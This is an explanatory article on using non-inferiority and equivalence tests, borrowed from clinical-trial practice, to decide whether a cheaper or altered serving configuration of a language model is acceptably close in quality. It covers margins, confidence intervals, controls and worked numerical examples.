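# Non-inferiority testing for inference-time changes to deployed language models

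## What has to be shown when a deployed model is served differently?

Non-inferiority testing is a statistical method for showing that a new option is not worse than an existing one by more than a stated amount. Medical researchers use it when a new treatment is cheaper or easier to take than the standard one and they want to know whether patients would lose much by switching. A company that runs a large language model often makes inference-time changes, which alter how the model is run without training it further. It usually does this to save money or time, and sometimes to alter the model's manner. Before replacing the current configuration (the serving setup now in use) with a candidate configuration (the proposed replacement), the company similarly needs to know what evidence would justify saying that the candidate is no less capable.

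### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The serving software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The rule for picking the token is the decoding method, which engineers call a sampler when it involves chance.

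Always aiming for the most probable text works badly for open-ended writing. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that it made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce bland passages that got stuck in loops. Sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent passages, which they attributed to the tens of thousands of tokens in the distribution's tail that are each improbable but together come up too often.

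The usual samplers therefore reshape the distribution or remove its least probable tokens. Temperature divides every logit by a number t before the softmax. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at t = 1, they have about 78%, 20% and 2% at t = 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at t = 2. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities, which gives 67% and 33% in this example when k = 2. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps more tokens when many continuations are plausible and fewer when one dominates. Services can combine these settings. Google Cloud's *Adjust parameter values* describes a pipeline that applies top-k, then top-p, then samples with temperature. At temperature 0 that service always takes the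 most probable token, but Google still describes the responses as only "mostly deterministic".

The system prompt and reasoning effort also matter here. The system prompt is a set of instructions, on matters such as tone, length and tool use, that the operator places before the user's messages. The model processes it as more text, so editing one line can change the probabilities of every token that follows. Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning the model writes before and during its answer.

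Customers do not always control these settings. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request to Claude Opus 5 returns an error if it sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, although the customer can still choose among five levels of effort. The provider alone chooses the sampler for such a model, so a customer whose results get worse under a new sampler cannot switch back.

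### Exact changes, approximations and intended changes

Some inference-time changes are meant to leave the output distribution (the probability of each possible response to a given prompt) exactly as it was. The main example is speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass. An acceptance rule then keeps or replaces each token so that the text provably has the same distribution as if the full model had worked alone. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, points out that this holds only for the strict acceptance rule. Engineers have proposed looser rules that run faster but give up the guarantee. When a change is exact, the company mainly has to show that its engineers implemented it correctly.

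Even then the outputs will not match word for word. Computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. That can change a token, and one changed token can change the rest of the answer. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions, reran it with nothing changed, and then tried three software or hardware changes that in theory should make no difference. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the questions flipped from right to wrong or back, even in the unchanged rerun, so a company that required identical answers would have to reject its current configuration. Overall accuracy moved by less than 0.2 points.

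Other changes only approximate the original computation. Quantization stores the model's numbers in fewer bits. A compressed cache does the same to the intermediate results that the model keeps from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The company knows that these changes alter the distribution and hopes that the effect is too small to matter. Sometimes it is, but Kübler and colleagues found that an 8-bit cache (together with 8-bit attention arithmetic) lowered the same Llama model's accuracy by 0.79 points, and 4-bit weights lowered it by 1.73 points. Losses can also be far larger and vary by task. Kaplan tested a form of early exit, which skips some of the model's layers. Quality on a seven-point scale fell by 0.7 points for English prose and by 2.5 points for multi-step mathematics, where the number of problems solved fell from 19 of 27 to 6.

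The remaining changes are meant to alter behaviour: an edit to the system prompt, a lower reasoning effort, a new temperature. A difference in the text therefore doesn't show whether they did harm. The company has to rule out an unwanted loss alongside the intended effect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two such changes to its coding tool in 2026. In March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to cut long waits, then reversed the change after about five weeks, having concluded that it was the wrong tradeoff. In April, it added a system-prompt line limiting the length of answers, then removed it after four days, having concluded that it had hurt coding quality.

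For approximations and intended changes, no theorem settles the matter in advance. Somebody has to measure, and the usual instrument is a benchmark.

### A benchmark score as an estimate

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions whose answers a person or a program can grade, and the score is usually the share that the model gets right. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions, so the score is an estimate that would have been different with another draw. Randomness in sampling the model's answers also affects the score. When Kaplan ran an unmodified model twice at temperature 0.7 on forty hard problems in mathematics and programming, the two runs were both right or both wrong on only 31 of them.

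The standard error measures how far a score typically is from the value it estimates. For right-or-wrong questions, Miller gives it as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of questions. A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

This requires deciding what the score estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on only the listed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. According to NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized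 accuracy. A company serving the public normally needs generalized accuracy, because it cares about questions that nobody has written yet.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes the dominant practice as reporting one accuracy figure per model and declaring the model with the higher figure better. Chandrahas reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

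To test whether a difference is "statistically significant", the analyst starts with a null hypothesis, here that the two configurations have the same accuracy. The analyst then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis were true. By convention, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%, though Kübler and colleagues remark that this threshold has no deeper meaning.

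The analyst makes a type I error by rejecting a true null hypothesis and reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and a type II error by failing to reject a false null hypothesis and missing a real difference. The 5% threshold caps the rate of type I errors, but nothing in the procedure caps the rate of type II errors. That rate depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Power depends on how large and how careful the experiment is.

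A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives a range of differences that fit the data. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that if researchers repeated the same study many times, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value.

### An invented example with 500 questions

Suppose a company tests its current configuration on 500 questions and its candidate on another 500, drawn independently from the same population. The current configuration gets 80% right and the candidate 78%. (These numbers are invented, as are all the others in this example.)

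The two standard errors are about 1.79 and 1.85 points. For independent sets, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.58 points. The observed change of −2 points is therefore 0.78 standard errors from zero, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.44, which is not significant by the usual convention.

The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is −2 ± 1.96 × 2.58, or about −7 to +3 points. The data therefore fit a small improvement and a seven-point loss about equally well, and a loss of that size would raise the share of wrong answers from 20% to 27%. A launch document that reported only "no significant loss of accuracy" would leave out this possibility. The p-value of 0.44 is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two configurations were equally accurate, not the probability that they are.

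In the table, the two scores stay the same and only the number of questions varies. The last column gives the power to detect a true fall from 80% to 75%.

| Questions per configuration | p-value | 95% interval for the change (points) | Chance of detecting a true 5-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | −13.3 to +9.3 | 13% |
| 500 | 0.44 | −7.0 to +3.0 | 47% |
| 2,000 | 0.12 | −4.5 to +0.5 | 97% |
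| 5,000 | 0.014 | −3.6 to −0.4 | over 99% |

A company whose candidate really had lost five points would miss the loss slightly more than half the time with 500 questions, and 87% of the time with 100.

Noise, like a small sample, makes a real loss harder to detect. Suppose the grading program misgrades one in five of the 500 answers at random. A configuration with a true accuracy of 80% then scores 68% on average, and one with a true accuracy of 75% scores 65%. The measured loss shrinks from five points to three, and the chance of detecting it drops from 47% to about 17%.

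### Who carries the burden of proof

The default assumption in an ordinary significance test is that nothing has changed, and only strong evidence can overturn it. This suits a researcher who wants to announce a discovery, because the researcher has to supply the evidence. When a company hopes to find no change, the test is a poor fit, because the burden of proof falls on whoever suspects harm. If the candidate is worse, every extra question and every repair to the grader makes the test harder to pass, so a team that wants to launch does best with a small, sloppy experiment. A tight budget is enough to produce one, even if nobody cheats.

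Altman and Bland (1995) described this problem in medicine in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, where they objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it had merely failed to find a significant difference. One of their examples was a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and sclerotherapy, which closes the veins by injection. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it enrolled 100. That gave it a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference its investigators considered worthwhile existed. The confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points, but the investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

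Even many non-significant results do not establish that there is no effect. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, but the pooled results showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognise this benefit because most of the individual trials had seemed to show nothing.

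A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so a high p-value is expected if nothing has changed, but also if something has changed and the test was too weak to detect it. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, tells biologists that conventional p-value analysis can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it. Kaplan makes the same point about cheaper ways of running language models, where a result "not significantly different from zero" does not establish equivalence.

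Collecting far more data does not fully solve the ordinary test's problem either, because a large enough experiment will detect losses too small to matter. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, Kübler and colleagues measured a loss of 0.29 points from the 8-bit cache over some 20,000 questions, with a p-value of 0.025 when they pooled all the benchmarks. The loss is probably real, but a company might still accept it for a cheaper service, and Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that a model with some loss of accuracy can be worth using. The ordinary test checks for any difference at all, but the company needs to know whether the loss is small enough to accept.

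A non-inferiority test addresses that question by reversing the presumption. It assumes that the candidate is worse by at least a margin fixed in advance, and the candidate passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. If the company in the invented example had set its margin at three points, the candidate would have failed because its interval reached down to −7, and the team that wanted to launch would have had to collect better evidence.

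## How do non-inferiority and equivalence tests work?

Let D be the candidate's accuracy minus the current configuration's accuracy, over the whole population of questions that the benchmark samples. A negative D means that the candidate is worse. The margin, m, is the largest loss that the company will treat as acceptable, and the company has to fix it before seeing the data. A non-inferiority test then sets two hypotheses against each other:

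- Null hypothesis: D ≤ −m. The candidate is worse by the margin or more.
- Alternative hypothesis: D > −m. The candidate is better, equal, or worse by less than the margin.

The analyst subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the observed difference to get the lower confidence bound, and the candidate passes if this bound is above −m. The multiplier is 1.645 because an estimate exceeds the true value by more than 1.645 standard errors only 5% of the time. A candidate whose true loss is exactly m therefore has a 5% chance of passing, and one with a larger loss has a smaller chance. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022) gives the same rule for medical trials and finds that these trials are often misunderstood.

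A type I error means launching a candidate that is worse by m or more. This hurts users, and the procedure caps its probability at 5%. A type II error means rejecting an acceptable candidate. This hurts the company, which can make the error less likely by paying for more questions.

In the invented example with 500 questions per configuration, the candidate scored 78% and the current configuration scored 80%, with a standard error of 2.58 points for the difference. The lower bound on the difference is −2 − 1.645 × 2.58, or about −6.2 points, so the candidate fails with a margin of 2 points. A tie would also have failed, with a lower bound of about −4.2 points. To pass, the candidate needed at least 411 correct answers against the current configuration's 400. A candidate as good as the current configuration would pass an experiment this small about one time in five.

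A candidate may fail the test only because the experiment was too small, so failing does not show that the candidate is unacceptable. It could still pass in a larger experiment.

### Equivalence and the two one-sided tests

A non-inferiority test puts no upper limit on D. An equivalence test must rule out a difference of m or more in either direction, so its null hypothesis is that D ≤ −m or D ≥ +m.

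The standard method for testing equivalence is TOST, short for two one-sided tests. The analyst tests the null hypotheses D ≤ −m and D ≥ +m separately, each at the 5% level, and declares equivalence only after rejecting both. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) set out the method for bioequivalence studies, which test whether two formulations of a drug, such as a brand-name pill and its generic copy, deliver the drug to the bloodstream to the same extent.

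Running two tests, each at the 5% level, still leaves at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring equivalence. D cannot be both below −m and above +m, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true, and the analyst can declare equivalence wrongly only by rejecting that one.

TOST succeeds exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m. The interval runs from 1.645 standard errors below the observed difference to 1.645 standard errors above it, which leaves 5% in each tail. The test against −m succeeds when the lower end is above −m, and the test against +m succeeds when the upper end is below +m. In the 500-question example, the 90% interval runs from about −6.2 to +2.2 points. It is more than 8 points wide, so it could not fit between −2 and +2 points even if it were centred on zero.

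A two-sided claim makes sense when a rise would be as unwelcome as a fall. Too much of a drug in the blood, for example, can be as harmful as too little. For a language model, the clearest case is a change that should leave the output distribution unchanged, such as strict speculative decoding. If accuracy rises after such a change, something in the implementation or the measurement is probably wrong. A company might also want equivalence because its customers compare results from month to month and need a stable scale. A non-inferiority test is enough when a company only wants to save money without harming users, because an unexpected improvement is then no reason to reject the candidate.

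### Why not require a powerful significance test?

For years, drug companies used an alternative that Schuirmann called the power approach, and he showed that it gives perverse results. Under this approach, the company would keep the ordinary significance test and accept a non-significant result as evidence of no harm, provided the experiment was large enough to have, say, 80% power to detect a loss of m.

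In Schuirmann's example, two formulations count as equivalent if they differ by less than 20 units, and a small study finds a difference of 10. If the standard error is 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is adequate, so the formulations pass the power approach's test for equivalence. If the standard error is 2, the same difference is significant, so they fail, even though the more precise study is stronger evidence against a difference of 20. TOST sensibly reverses both results, and the formulations pass only when the standard error is 2.

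The power approach also fails to limit how often it wrongly declares equivalence. Schuirmann calculated that this rate, which many users believed was at most 5%, could reach 6.0% in a study of about a dozen people and 9.6% in a somewhat larger one, and that the maximum approaches 20% as studies grow. In very precise studies the rate falls almost to zero, but the method then also rejects formulations whose small differences don't matter.

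### From generic drugs to treatments and models

Regulators applied the same reasoning to trials of whether treatments work. The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which American, European and Japanese regulators agree on common rules, covered it in its E9 guideline (Federal Register, 1998). Under E9, the protocol of an equivalence or non-inferiority trial should explicitly state that aim and specify the margin. E9 also calls it inappropriate to conclude equivalence or non-inferiority from a non-significant result in a test of no difference.

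According to the FDA's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the usual reason for accepting such trials is ethical. When an effective treatment exists for a deadly disease, researchers cannot give some patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the old one. If the new drug is not much worse than a drug known to work, they infer that it would have beaten a placebo. The word "non-inferior" can therefore mislead, because in many drug trials it supports the claim that the new drug works, not that it works as well as the old one.

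The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) distinguishes absolute efficacy (better than a placebo) from relative efficacy (not worse than the existing treatment by more than an acceptable amount). A company that changes its sampler is interested in relative efficacy, because nobody doubts that the candidate is better than no model.

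Regulators and researchers disagree about the error rate. Schuirmann ran each one-sided test at 5%. In E9, as published in the Federal Register, the ICH preferred half the conventional two-sided rate, or 2.5%, and the FDA's 2016 guidance follows that convention. The EMA draft, which does not cover bioequivalence studies, also applies 2.5% to equivalence comparisons, so the 95% confidence interval has to fit inside the margins. Work on language models has mostly used 5%. Kaplan tested equivalence at that rate, and so does Singh (2026) in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*.

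With 5,000 questions per configuration and the same invented scores of 80% and 78%, the lower bound is about −3.3 points at an error rate of 5% and −3.6 points at 2.5%. A company with a margin of 3.5 points would launch at 5% but not at 2.5%, so it has to fix the error rate in advance along with the margin.

Developers of language models have barely begun to follow these rules. Singh examined 16 claims, from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None had a numerical margin stated in advance, and five included too few numbers for a reader to assess them. In medicine, *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials* found that 96% of reports on non-inferiority trials defined a margin, as did 86% of reports on equivalence trials. The comparison somewhat favors medicine, because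 those trials had already declared which kind of test they were running.

### Reading the interval

Defining a margin does not guarantee that the result will be interpreted correctly. Of the 209 medical reports it covered, the same review judged the conclusion wrong in 14 and incomprehensible in another 30. To help with this, the CONSORT group, which publishes standards for reporting trials, extended its checklist in *Reporting of noninferiority and equivalence randomized trials* (2006). The EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013) lists Altman, who had written about absence of evidence with Bland, as an author of the revised version.

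CONSORT's scheme compares the confidence interval with both zero and the margin. The table applies it to six invented 95% intervals for D, with a margin of 2 points.

| 95% interval for D (points) | Verdict | What else the interval shows |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 to +2.8 | Superior | The candidate is also non-inferior, but not equivalent, since the gain could exceed 2 points |
| −1.2 to +1.0 | Non-inferior | The candidate is also equivalent |
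| −1.7 to −0.3 | Non-inferior | The candidate is significantly worse |
| −3.1 to +0.7 | Inconclusive | There may be no loss, or one beyond the margin |
| −3.4 to −0.4 | Inconclusive | The candidate is significantly worse, but perhaps by less than the margin |
| −5.2 to −2.6 | Inferior | The loss exceeds the margin |

(Readers who consult the FDA's diagrams will find them reversed, because the FDA subtracts the new treatment from the old one and checks the upper end of the interval.)

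After showing non-inferiority, a company can use the same data to claim superiority, since this amounts to repeating the test with a margin of zero. The EMA accepts this only if the company planned for it in the protocol and controlled the error rate across all its tests.

A candidate can be significantly worse and still non-inferior, because the two verdicts use different thresholds. "Significantly worse" means that the data rule out a D of zero or more, and "non-inferior" means that they rule out a loss of m or more. A precise experiment can rule out both. In the invented example with 5,000 questions per configuration, the 95% interval ran from −3.6 to −0.4 points. With a margin of 4 points, the candidate would pass, although the company could be fairly sure that it had made the model worse.

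This happens in real trials, though rarely. Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017), in *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation*, reviewed 182 non-inferiority comparisons from five leading medical journals and found three cases. One compared targeted with whole-breast radiotherapy for breast cancer. Local recurrence was 0.7 percentage points more common with the targeted treatment, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 1.4 points. The whole interval was below the margin of 2.5 points, so the targeted treatment counted as non-inferior.

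Aberegg and colleagues object that the scheme favours new treatments. A new treatment is labelled "superior" if it is significantly better by any amount, but "inferior" only if the whole confidence interval lies beyond the margin. Of the 22 comparisons in which the new treatment was significantly worse, four were labelled inferior and fifteen inconclusive. In one trial of antibiotics in place of surgery for appendicitis, treatment failed 27 percentage points more often with antibiotics, but the result was inconclusive because the interval started at about 21 points, below the 24-point margin.

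Their objection is stronger for the inconclusive cases than for the non-inferior ones. Anyone who sets a margin has already agreed to accept a small loss in exchange for some other advantage, so it is consistent to accept a small loss that has been measured precisely. But there has to be an advantage, and Aberegg and colleagues found no stated or inferable one in 18 of the 163 trials they reviewed. In the inconclusive cases, the label hides a finding that most patients would want to know. Both problems largely disappear if the report gives the interval beside the verdict. For example, a company could write that its candidate "loses between 0.4 and 3.6 points, which is within our margin of 4", but it could not honestly claim that the candidate "shows no loss".

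### How careless measurement can produce a pass

A small experiment can help a candidate pass an ordinary test by failing to detect a real difference. It doesn't help in a non-inferiority test, because the candidate fails if the confidence interval extends below −m, and a small experiment makes that interval wider. Some other kinds of sloppiness can still help a candidate pass.

The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an ICH guideline, distinguishes errors that only add variance from errors that shrink the difference between the treatments. Added variance widens the confidence interval and makes non-inferiority harder to show, so the trial's sponsor has good reason to reduce it. Errors that shrink the difference move the estimate towards zero, which makes non-inferiority easier to show.

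The 5% cap on false passes holds only if the experiment measures the right difference. The hypothetical grading program that misgrades one answer in five breaks this condition, because it shrinks a true loss of 5 points to a measured 3. Suppose the company sets a margin of 4 points and runs 5,000 questions on each configuration. With a perfect grader, the candidate has about a 0.2% chance of passing at the 5% level. With the faulty grader, the measured loss is inside the margin, and the chance of passing rises to about 28%. With 20,000 questions, it rises to about 68%, because more data narrow the interval around the wrong value.

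Regulators therefore require assay sensitivity, which is the ability of an experiment to reveal a real loss of the relevant size if one exists. A trial demonstrates this sensitivity when it finds one treatment better than another, but not when it finds the two similar. The FDA quotes a regulation, in force since 1985, under which similarity can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective".

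Antidepressants work, but even well-run trials often fail to distinguish them from a placebo. If a new antidepressant looks similar to an old one in a trial with no placebo group, the new drug might be just as good, or a placebo might have looked similar in that trial too. The FDA notes that only a few of more than 30 trials of beta-blockers after a heart attack showed a significant benefit.

Many of the flaws that the ICH lists in E10 have close counterparts in language model testing. Some patients do not take their assigned drug. Similarly, a faulty setting might leave the old sampler running during the candidate's test, so that the company compares the current configuration with itself. Some patients would have recovered anyway, and some benchmark questions are so easy that any plausible configuration answers them. Such questions cannot reveal a difference between configurations, and neither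 can questions that are far too hard. Assessors who know that every patient is receiving a real drug may read borderline results as normal, and human graders who expect two configurations to be equally good may score them alike.

Missing data need similar care. Patients who drop out of a trial have often failed to respond to treatment, and requests that time out may be disproportionately hard. If the candidate times out more often and the analyst drops those questions, the comparison understates the loss. Counting timeouts as wrong answers avoids this and also matches what the user experienced.

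### Rerunning the current configuration

In a drug trial without a placebo group, researchers have to use evidence from outside the trial to argue for assay sensitivity. They show that earlier trials reliably distinguished the old drug from a placebo, and assume that the old drug performed as well in the new trial. The FDA calls this the constancy assumption, and it can fail when standard treatment changes. For example, ACE inhibitors reduced deaths from heart failure in trials where patients also took diuretics and often digoxin. Patients now commonly take beta-blockers and spironolactone as well, and the FDA says that nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors would still reduce deaths when added to those drugs.

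A company testing a language model seldom needs this assumption. It wants to compare the candidate with the current configuration, and it can rerun the current configuration beside the candidate, giving both every question and using the same grader. This resembles a crossover trial in medicine, where each patient receives both treatments in turn. Researchers running those trials have to worry that the first treatment will affect the response to the second, but this problem doesn't arise when a model answers each request separately.

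The company has to make the assumption again if it saves money by comparing the candidate with a stored score. Singh ran one unchanged model on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and altered only the rule that a program used to find the final answer in the model's text. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, though the model's output was identical. If somebody had updated that rule between the stored run and the new one, the resulting change in score would have been far larger than almost any effect of a new sampler.

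Rerunning the current configuration does not by itself establish assay sensitivity, because a bad grader or useless questions will make both runs equally uninformative. Medical researchers would ideally test for it by adding a third group of patients who receive a placebo. If the trial can distinguish the old drug from the placebo, it is sensitive. The EMA calls this design the best scientifically but often hard to justify ethically. A company can add a deliberately weakened model to a benchmark without this ethical problem, because the model's wrong answers to test questions harm nobody.

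### Null and positive controls

A weakened model used in this way is a positive control, a comparison known to contain a loss. Similarly, when a trial aims to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect, the FDA's E10 text recommends that it ordinarily include another treatment that does. If the side effect does not appear with that treatment, the trial could not have detected it in the new drug. A null control is a comparison known to contain no difference. The simplest one runs the current configuration against itself.

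Kaplan used both kinds when measuring cheaper ways of running language models. Another language model rated each response from 1 to 7 without knowing which method produced it, and Kaplan set the equivalence margin at 0.3 points. Two runs of the unmodified model on 220 prompts differed by 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08, which is within the margin. Another null control used strict speculative decoding, which uses much more complicated software. During development, this control exposed two bugs that would otherwise have looked like effects on quality.

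A null control, which tests a change that should have no effect, can come out significantly worse and still fall within the margin. When Kaplan repeated the speculative decoding control on a Llama model, the difference was −0.14 points, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01. This could be chance, since a 95% interval misses the true value in one run out of twenty, or it could be a small fault in the software. Repeating the test with fresh prompts would help to tell the two apart.

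For positive controls, Kaplan used two versions of early exit that had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier tests. The new experiment detected both losses and ranked them correctly, though both were about twice as large as before, partly because the new prompts included harder mathematics. This is good evidence that the ratings detect real damage, but weaker evidence that they would detect a loss of 0.3 points, the size that mattered for the verdict, because both controls had much larger losses.

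A positive control is most informative when its loss is close to the margin. On a benchmark, a company can create such a loss by using a smaller model to answer some of the questions. If the smaller model scores 20 points below the current configuration, using it for a randomly chosen tenth of the questions lowers expected accuracy by 2 points. The company should then check that the experiment measures a loss of about 2 points, with an interval that excludes zero. Checking only that the control fails the non-inferiority test is not enough, because almost any change fails that test if the experiment is small enough.

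Even a well-sized control shows only that the benchmark can detect the kind of damage the control contains. A smaller model makes more mistakes on hard questions of every sort, whereas a compressed cache might cause errors mainly on long documents. A benchmark without long documents could detect the smaller model's errors and still miss severe damage from the cache.

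## How large a loss may be called negligible?

A non-inferiority test takes the margin as given, and the result can depend on it. In the invented example with 5,000 questions per configuration, the candidate would pass with a margin of 4 points and fail with a margin of 3. The right margin depends on how much harm the company should be willing to accept, which the test data cannot show.

Dutta and colleagues (2024), who studied compressed models, treated accuracy differences of up to 2% as negligible, a range that Kübler and colleagues call arbitrary. If a hypothetical service answered a million requests a day and its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points, 20,000 more requests would fail every day. Instead of picking a round number, a company could base its limit on the harm to users, the savings from the change, an earlier improvement it wants to keep, or the random variation in the model's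 own scores.

### The harm to users

The EMA draft calls for a clinical justification whenever a trial is meant to show relative efficacy. Investigators should explain what the loss would mean for patients, preferably after consulting experts or patient representatives, and should cite earlier trials in which researchers judged a difference of that size to be irrelevant. The margin should also be smaller than the smallest difference that patients would consider important. For example, if users start to care about a loss when it reaches 3 points, the margin should be less than 3 points.

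A company can do something similar by collecting questions that the current configuration gets right and a weaker one gets wrong, and estimating how much each failure would harm a user. Asking whether users would notice the change is a poor substitute. After a 1-point loss, someone who sends ten requests a day would see one extra failure every ten days and would probably not notice, but a service that handles a million requests a day would produce 10,000 extra failures daily.

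Benchmark scores don't directly measure harm to users. The EMA warns that a margin is hard to interpret when the correlation between the measured outcome and the outcomes that matter to patients is weak or unknown, and benchmarks usually have this problem. For example, a 2-point loss on school arithmetic might affect almost nobody who uses a writing assistant.

### What the change saves

A loss can be worth accepting if the change brings something in return. In the simplest calculation, the break-even loss is the saving per request divided by the cost of one extra failure. In an invented example, a new decoding method saves 0.1 cents per request and a failed answer wastes 10 cents' worth of the user's time, so the break-even loss is 1 percentage point. If the failure is instead a software bug that takes $2 worth of work to find, the break-even loss falls to 0.05 points. The margin should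 not exceed the break-even loss, because a candidate that loses that much brings no net benefit.

This calculation subtracts the user's loss from the company's saving as if both belonged to the same person. A company that keeps the whole saving can easily persuade itself that the trade is good. The case for the trade is stronger if users get lower prices, shorter waits or higher usage limits, though they may still disagree, as they did when Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort in Claude Code.

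Regulators differ on whether a side benefit can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows a wider margin if the new drug has fewer serious side effects or another advantage over existing treatments. Under the EMA draft, a proven advantage can outweigh a modest loss in the final decision, but investigators may not widen the margin in advance because of an advantage they merely assume. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* (2021) describes a case from cardiology that supports this caution. Bioresorbable scaffolds, an alternative to metal stents, were supposed to cause fewer late clots and require a shorter course of medication, but later experience showed that such expected benefits can be absent, or that the new device can even do worse.

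A company can usually measure its saving before it tests for a loss, which makes the EMA's objection easier to meet. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) reports results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, compressed from 16 bits per parameter to averages of 6.55 and 3.59 bits. On a chat workload, the 3.59-bit version produced about 65% more text per chip than the 6.55-bit version, but it scored 2.3 points lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. A company could decide whether the extra output is worth the lower score.

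The saving has to be measured per finished answer, however. When Helcig and colleagues compressed Qwen3-8B, a smaller reasoning model, to 4.72 bits, it wrote 2.2% more reasoning tokens on arithmetic problems. That increase offsets little of a nearly twofold speedup, but it would offset most of a 3% saving per token.

### Keeping a share of a known gain

Drug regulators often derive the margin from the old drug's benefit over a placebo. The FDA calls the whole of that benefit M1 and the largest acceptable loss M2. M2 can never exceed M1, because a drug that lost more than M1 might be no better than a placebo.

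The FDA illustrates this with reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks that a trial compared with streptokinase. Earlier trials suggested that streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower 95% bound of 2.1. The FDA cautiously took the lower bound as M1. It decided that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. Reteplase met that margin and the FDA approved it.

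For a language model, the previous model or a cheaper one the company already offers could take the place of the placebo. Suppose the current model scored 6 points above its predecessor, with a 95% interval from 4 to 8 (again, invented numbers). M1 would be 4 points, since a configuration that lost more than that might leave users no better off than before the upgrade. A company that wanted to keep three quarters of those 4 points would set its margin at 1 point.

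The choice of a share such as three quarters or half has been disputed. In its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected that M2 rests on a "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood decision". It wanted ruling out a loss of M1 to be enough for approval. The FDA kept M2 in the final guidance, but acknowledged that preserving 50% of the control's effect is typical partly because preserving more would require impractically large trials.

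The EMA's more basic objection is that a fraction of the old drug's effect doesn't measure how much the loss matters to a patient. If the effect is large, losing even a small fraction of it can be serious. The same applies to models. If an upgrade raised accuracy by 30 points, losing half of that gain would lower accuracy by 15 points, which is too large a loss to call negligible. M1 is therefore useful as an upper limit on the margin, but the margin must still be justified in terms of the harm that a loss of that size would do.

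### The model's own variation

Developers usually recommend settings under which a model samples its answers, so even an uncompressed model's benchmark scores vary by about 1% from run to run. Helcig and colleagues argue that users already tolerate differences of this size, and they call a compressed model "task-lossless" if its accuracy stays within this variation. In practice, they require it to keep at least 99% of the original's score, averaged over several benchmarks.

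A loss smaller than the run-to-run variation can still matter. Random variation makes some runs a little better and others a little worse, so it almost cancels out over a million requests, but a 1-point loss remains however many requests the model answers. Run-to-run variation shows which losses are hard to detect in an experiment of a given size, but it doesn't show whether those losses are harmless.

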